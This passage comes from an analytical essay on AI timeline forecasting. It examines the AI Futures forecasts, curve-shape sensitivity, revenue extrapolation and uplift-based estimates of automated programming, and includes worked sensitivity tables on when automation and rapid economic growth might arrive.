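The group's members publish their forecasting record, which is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate later revised to about 75%. Their dates have also moved a lot. Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the automation of programming went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and to November 2027 in August. The August model's results depend heavily on the user's judgement. Three people who used it had middle dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. The dates by which they thought automation 90% likely were April 2030, January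 2050 and October 2070. A simpler model by METR's Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, put near-complete automation of AI research in about 2032.

### Curves that reach any answer, and charts that can't

A forecast can depend more on the assumed shape of a curve than on the data. The original *AI 2027* forecast gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Critics objected in 2025 that the dates such a curve predicts barely depend on the starting horizon. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever it is today.

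Suppose the target is a task that takes a person 2,000 hours, about a working year. The curve reaches it in 27 months from a one-hour horizon and in 33 months from a one-minute horizon. Starting with a horizon sixty times shorter therefore delays the forecast by only six months, compared with two years if the doubling time were constant. Because the forecast date depends so little on the present state of AI, it comes mainly from the assumed shape of the curve, which a few years of data can't establish. Lifland and colleagues accept that people strongly disagree about the shape and that it leads to vastly different predictions, which is one reason they looked for other methods.

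One of those other methods uses revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, and companies do seem to be paying for something useful. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in spring 2026. At that rate, it would reach $9 trillion after another three years and $2,700 trillion after six, about 24 times the present world economy.

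Extending a chart of AI revenue to several trillion dollars a year doesn't show whether AI will become a very profitable tool or a replacement for workers. Arguing that only AGI could produce that much revenue is circular, because it assumes the growth will continue, which by the same argument requires AGI. A sandwich chain growing at 15% a year would also outgrow the American economy if it kept up that pace for long enough, but this isn't evidence that it will invent AGI. Actual AI revenue of several trillion dollars a year would be much better evidence, since it would be hard to earn without doing a large share of the world's office work.

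People who know the same evidence still predict very different dates. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who ran the study of training data with Han, expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, in the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a middle estimate of 2040 for full automation.

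Part of that ten-year gap exists because full automation includes physical work and matching experts might not. The rest depends largely on how far success in mathematics carries over to other work. Computers can check a proof, but nobody can quickly check whether a new direction in AI research was a good one, and METR's November results suggest that this difference still matters. That favours a longer wait than Patel's, but we can't tell from this how much longer, because models could get better at judgement as suddenly as they did at proofs.

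### One argument from premise to date

The August update from Lifland and colleagues contains a forecast simple enough to follow all the way through. It concerns uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Programming counts as automated when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were:

- AI now makes programmers twice as fast.
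- The gain, which is the uplift minus one, doubles every five months.
- Programming is automated when the uplift reaches 20.

The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, it would reach 19 in May 2028, 21 months after August 2026.

Each premise is open to doubt. In an experiment reported in February, METR (2026) measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but it considers that result unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers stayed out of the study rather than work without AI. The doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, adjusted by judgement. In another survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The gain more than tripled in the year to March 2026, and respondents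 expected it to grow by only half in the next, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months, though for value rather than speed.

| Premise changed | Doublings needed | Date programming is automated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2, not 2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Automation needs an uplift of 100, not 20 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| The gain doubles every 10 months | 4.2 | early 2030 |
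| The gain doubles every 20 months | 4.2 | late 2033 |

Large errors in the starting point or the threshold shift the predicted arrival date by a year. Uncertainty about whether the pace of growth will last makes a much larger difference, but it is also the easiest to resolve, by checking how much AI speeds up programmers. With a five-month doubling time, AI should make programmers more than six times as fast by August 2027, compared with only about 2.5 times with a 20-month doubling time.

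None of these dates is a date for transformative AI. Automated programming has to lead to machines that can do nearly all work, and those have to raise growth. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that growth will pass 30% a year by 2045, and starts from these guesses:

- There is an 80% chance that the uplift trend holds until programming is automated.
- If it holds, there is a 70% chance that machines can do nearly all work by 2040. If it breaks, the chance is 25%.
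- If machines can do nearly all work by 2040, there is a 40% chance that growth passes 30% by 2045.

The chance that machines can do nearly all work by 2040 is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 61%. Multiplying by 40% gives 24%. The forecaster can then question one guess at a time.

| Guess changed | Chance of 30% growth by 2045 |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The trend has a 40% chance of holding, not 80% | 17% |
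| The chance of nearly full automation is 35% if the trend holds, not 70% | 13% |
| The chance that growth follows is 10%, not 40% | 6% |

These guesses are only an illustration, but many others would produce the same pattern. Halving confidence in the trend lowers the answer by less than a third, because AI could still arrive by a slower route. Taking weak links seriously lowers it by three-quarters. Yet most public argument about timelines is about the trend. Even if AI could do all white-collar work by 2028, the supply of builders, nurses and power stations would still limit economic growth, so a person could accept the whole AI Futures forecast and still expect growth well below 30% for some years. Such AI might still count as transformative under Muehlhauser's broader definition, which is another reason to ask what a forecaster means by the word.

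### What each kind of argument can support

| Argument | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| A curve fitted to past world output | Another large rise in growth is possible | Any date for AI |
| Growth models in which machines do the work | Growth would probably rise well above today's rate after nearly full automation | When automation comes, or exactly how fast growth would be |
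| The length of tasks AI completes | What AI will do in checkable software work over the next year or two | When AI will do jobs that need judgement or physical skill |
| Pretraining loss | How strong a model will be before reinforcement learning | Which abilities will arrive, and when |
| Measured speed-ups in AI research | Whether AI has begun to speed up its own development | Whether the loop will keep getting stronger |
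| Revenue | Whether customers find AI useful | Whether the next step is AGI |

Agreement between these arguments adds less confidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues found that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for automated programming, and took this as mildly encouraging. But all three measures rise when a company releases a better coding model, and all three had just grown unusually fast for a year. If a one-off gain from reinforcement learning caused that growth, the three forecasts would be wrong together. More independent checks would be how quickly AI improves at work outside software, such as robots learning to wire a building, and whether AI research speeds up again at companies where it has already sped up once.
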